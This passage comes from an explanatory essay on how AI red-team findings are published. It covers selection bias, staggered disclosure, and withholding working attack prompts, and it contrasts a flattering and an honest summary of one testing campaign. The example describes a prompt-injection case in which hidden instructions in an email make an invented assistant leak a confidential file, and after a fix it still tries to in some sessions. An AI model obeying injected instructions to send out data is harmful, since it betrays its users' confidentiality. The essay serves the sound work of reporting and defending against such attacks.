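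It would also have given other testers useful leads. Participants found that Llama could give harmful information when asked in certain languages other than English, and that some categories in NIST's risk framework were too vague to use. Both findings can be reported without publishing a working attack. A developer could have checked its own safeguards in more languages, and NIST could have explained how it planned to clarify the categories.

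Campaigners and news organisations can choose the most alarming red-team result, just as a developer can publish only its best one. If ten teams each tested the invented assistant on 200 random goals, and the true attack success rate was 14%, the highest of their ten results would be nearly 18% on average. A newspaper that covered only that team would report a real result but overstate the success rate.

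One remedy is to announce a test before anyone knows the results, with a date for publishing them. The public can then notice if a report doesn't appear, as long as the announcement stays online. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a web page about agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, less than a week after announcing them (Reuters, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). The page covered agreements, not test results, and its removal doesn't mean that anyone suppressed a finding, but the removal made it harder for the public to know which results to ask for.

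### Publishing without helping attackers

Walsh told Cybernews that the GAO had a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release its findings, and that staying silent would have been like "putting your head in the sand". Releasing the report carries a real risk, because attackers can learn from it that ordinary chatbots can help them and that safeguards can be beaten within a day. But without it, the public would have had to rely on the companies' own accounts, and legislators would have had less reason to ask for better protection.

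Releasing the findings without the prompts was a reasonable compromise. The public learned that the safeguards had failed, but anyone hoping to repeat the attack would still have to find a way past them. Withholding the platforms' names is harder to justify on safety grounds alone, because users have an interest in knowing how their own chatbot failed. But it does prevent readers from ranking four products from one test each.

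News stories included some details of the proposed targets and logistics. Readers can judge the failure without knowing the type of building or how an attacker would approach it. Reporters could leave such details out and use the space to report the number of tests and what the investigators contributed.

Withholding details also hinders developers. In a letter to the GAO, Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. The GAO could share the full conversation only with the company concerned. If a company needs time to fix a fault, investigators can agree to delay publication briefly, with a fixed end date so that the delay doesn't become permanent.

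A detail generally belongs in a public report if it helps readers judge the risk more than it helps attackers. Publishing the exact wording of a working attack usually helps attackers more, even after the developer fixes the weakness, because other products may still have it.

### Two summaries of one campaign

The developer of the invented assistant could publish this summary, in which every number is correct:

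> **Assistant withstands 86% of attacks**
>
> Testers spent 79 hours attacking our assistant. It withstood 172 of 200 attacks, and 96% of the problems they found were below critical severity. It gave no dangerous technical advice in 40 attempts. We have since added a protection for email, and the assistant sent no confidential files to outsiders in 60 test sessions.

A sound summary of the same campaign would read quite differently:

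> **Malicious email made assistant leak a confidential file in tests**
>
> Testers attacked version 2.3 of our assistant in English and Spanish, with its filters on. They made one attempt at each of 200 goals. An automated judge counted 28 successes (14%). After correcting for the judge's errors, we estimate a true rate of about 6% to 17%. Reviewers graded one success critical, four high, 11 medium and 12 low. In the critical case, hidden instructions in an email made the assistant send a confidential file to an outsider. It did so again in 6 of 20 repeat sessions. Version 2.4 asks the user before emailing a new recipient. It sent no files in 60 sessions, but tried to in 17, and a user could approve the request by mistake. Outgoing email is now off by default. Testers got no dangerous technical advice from 40 direct requests, but they did not try long conversations on that subject or test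 hidden instructions in Spanish. We do not know how often real attackers will target the assistant.

The table explains how the first summary misleads.

| Statement in the first summary | What readers would miss |
|---|---|
| "79 hours" | Only 8 of those hours went on dangerous technical advice, and some combinations of attack and language had no tests at all. |
| "Withstood 172 of 200 attacks" | Testers tried each goal once, while a real attacker could keep trying. |
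| "96% of the problems" were "below critical severity" | The other 4% is the leaked payroll file or something equally damaging. |
| "No dangerous technical advice in 40 attempts" | All 40 were direct requests, and a success rate of up to about 7% would still fit the result. |
| "No confidential files" sent "in 60 test sessions" | The assistant still tried to send one in 17 sessions, and only the approval step stopped it. |

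The first summary also leaves out the version, so a customer still using 2.3 wouldn't know that their copy lacks the new protection. Leaving out the judge's errors, however, makes the developer look slightly worse, since the corrected rate suggests that the assistant withstood about 89% of the attacks.

The sound summary is more than twice as long, and a news site might have room for only one sentence of it. That sentence should be about the leaked file: "In tests, a malicious email made the assistant leak a confidential file, and the current fix relies on users to refuse the request."
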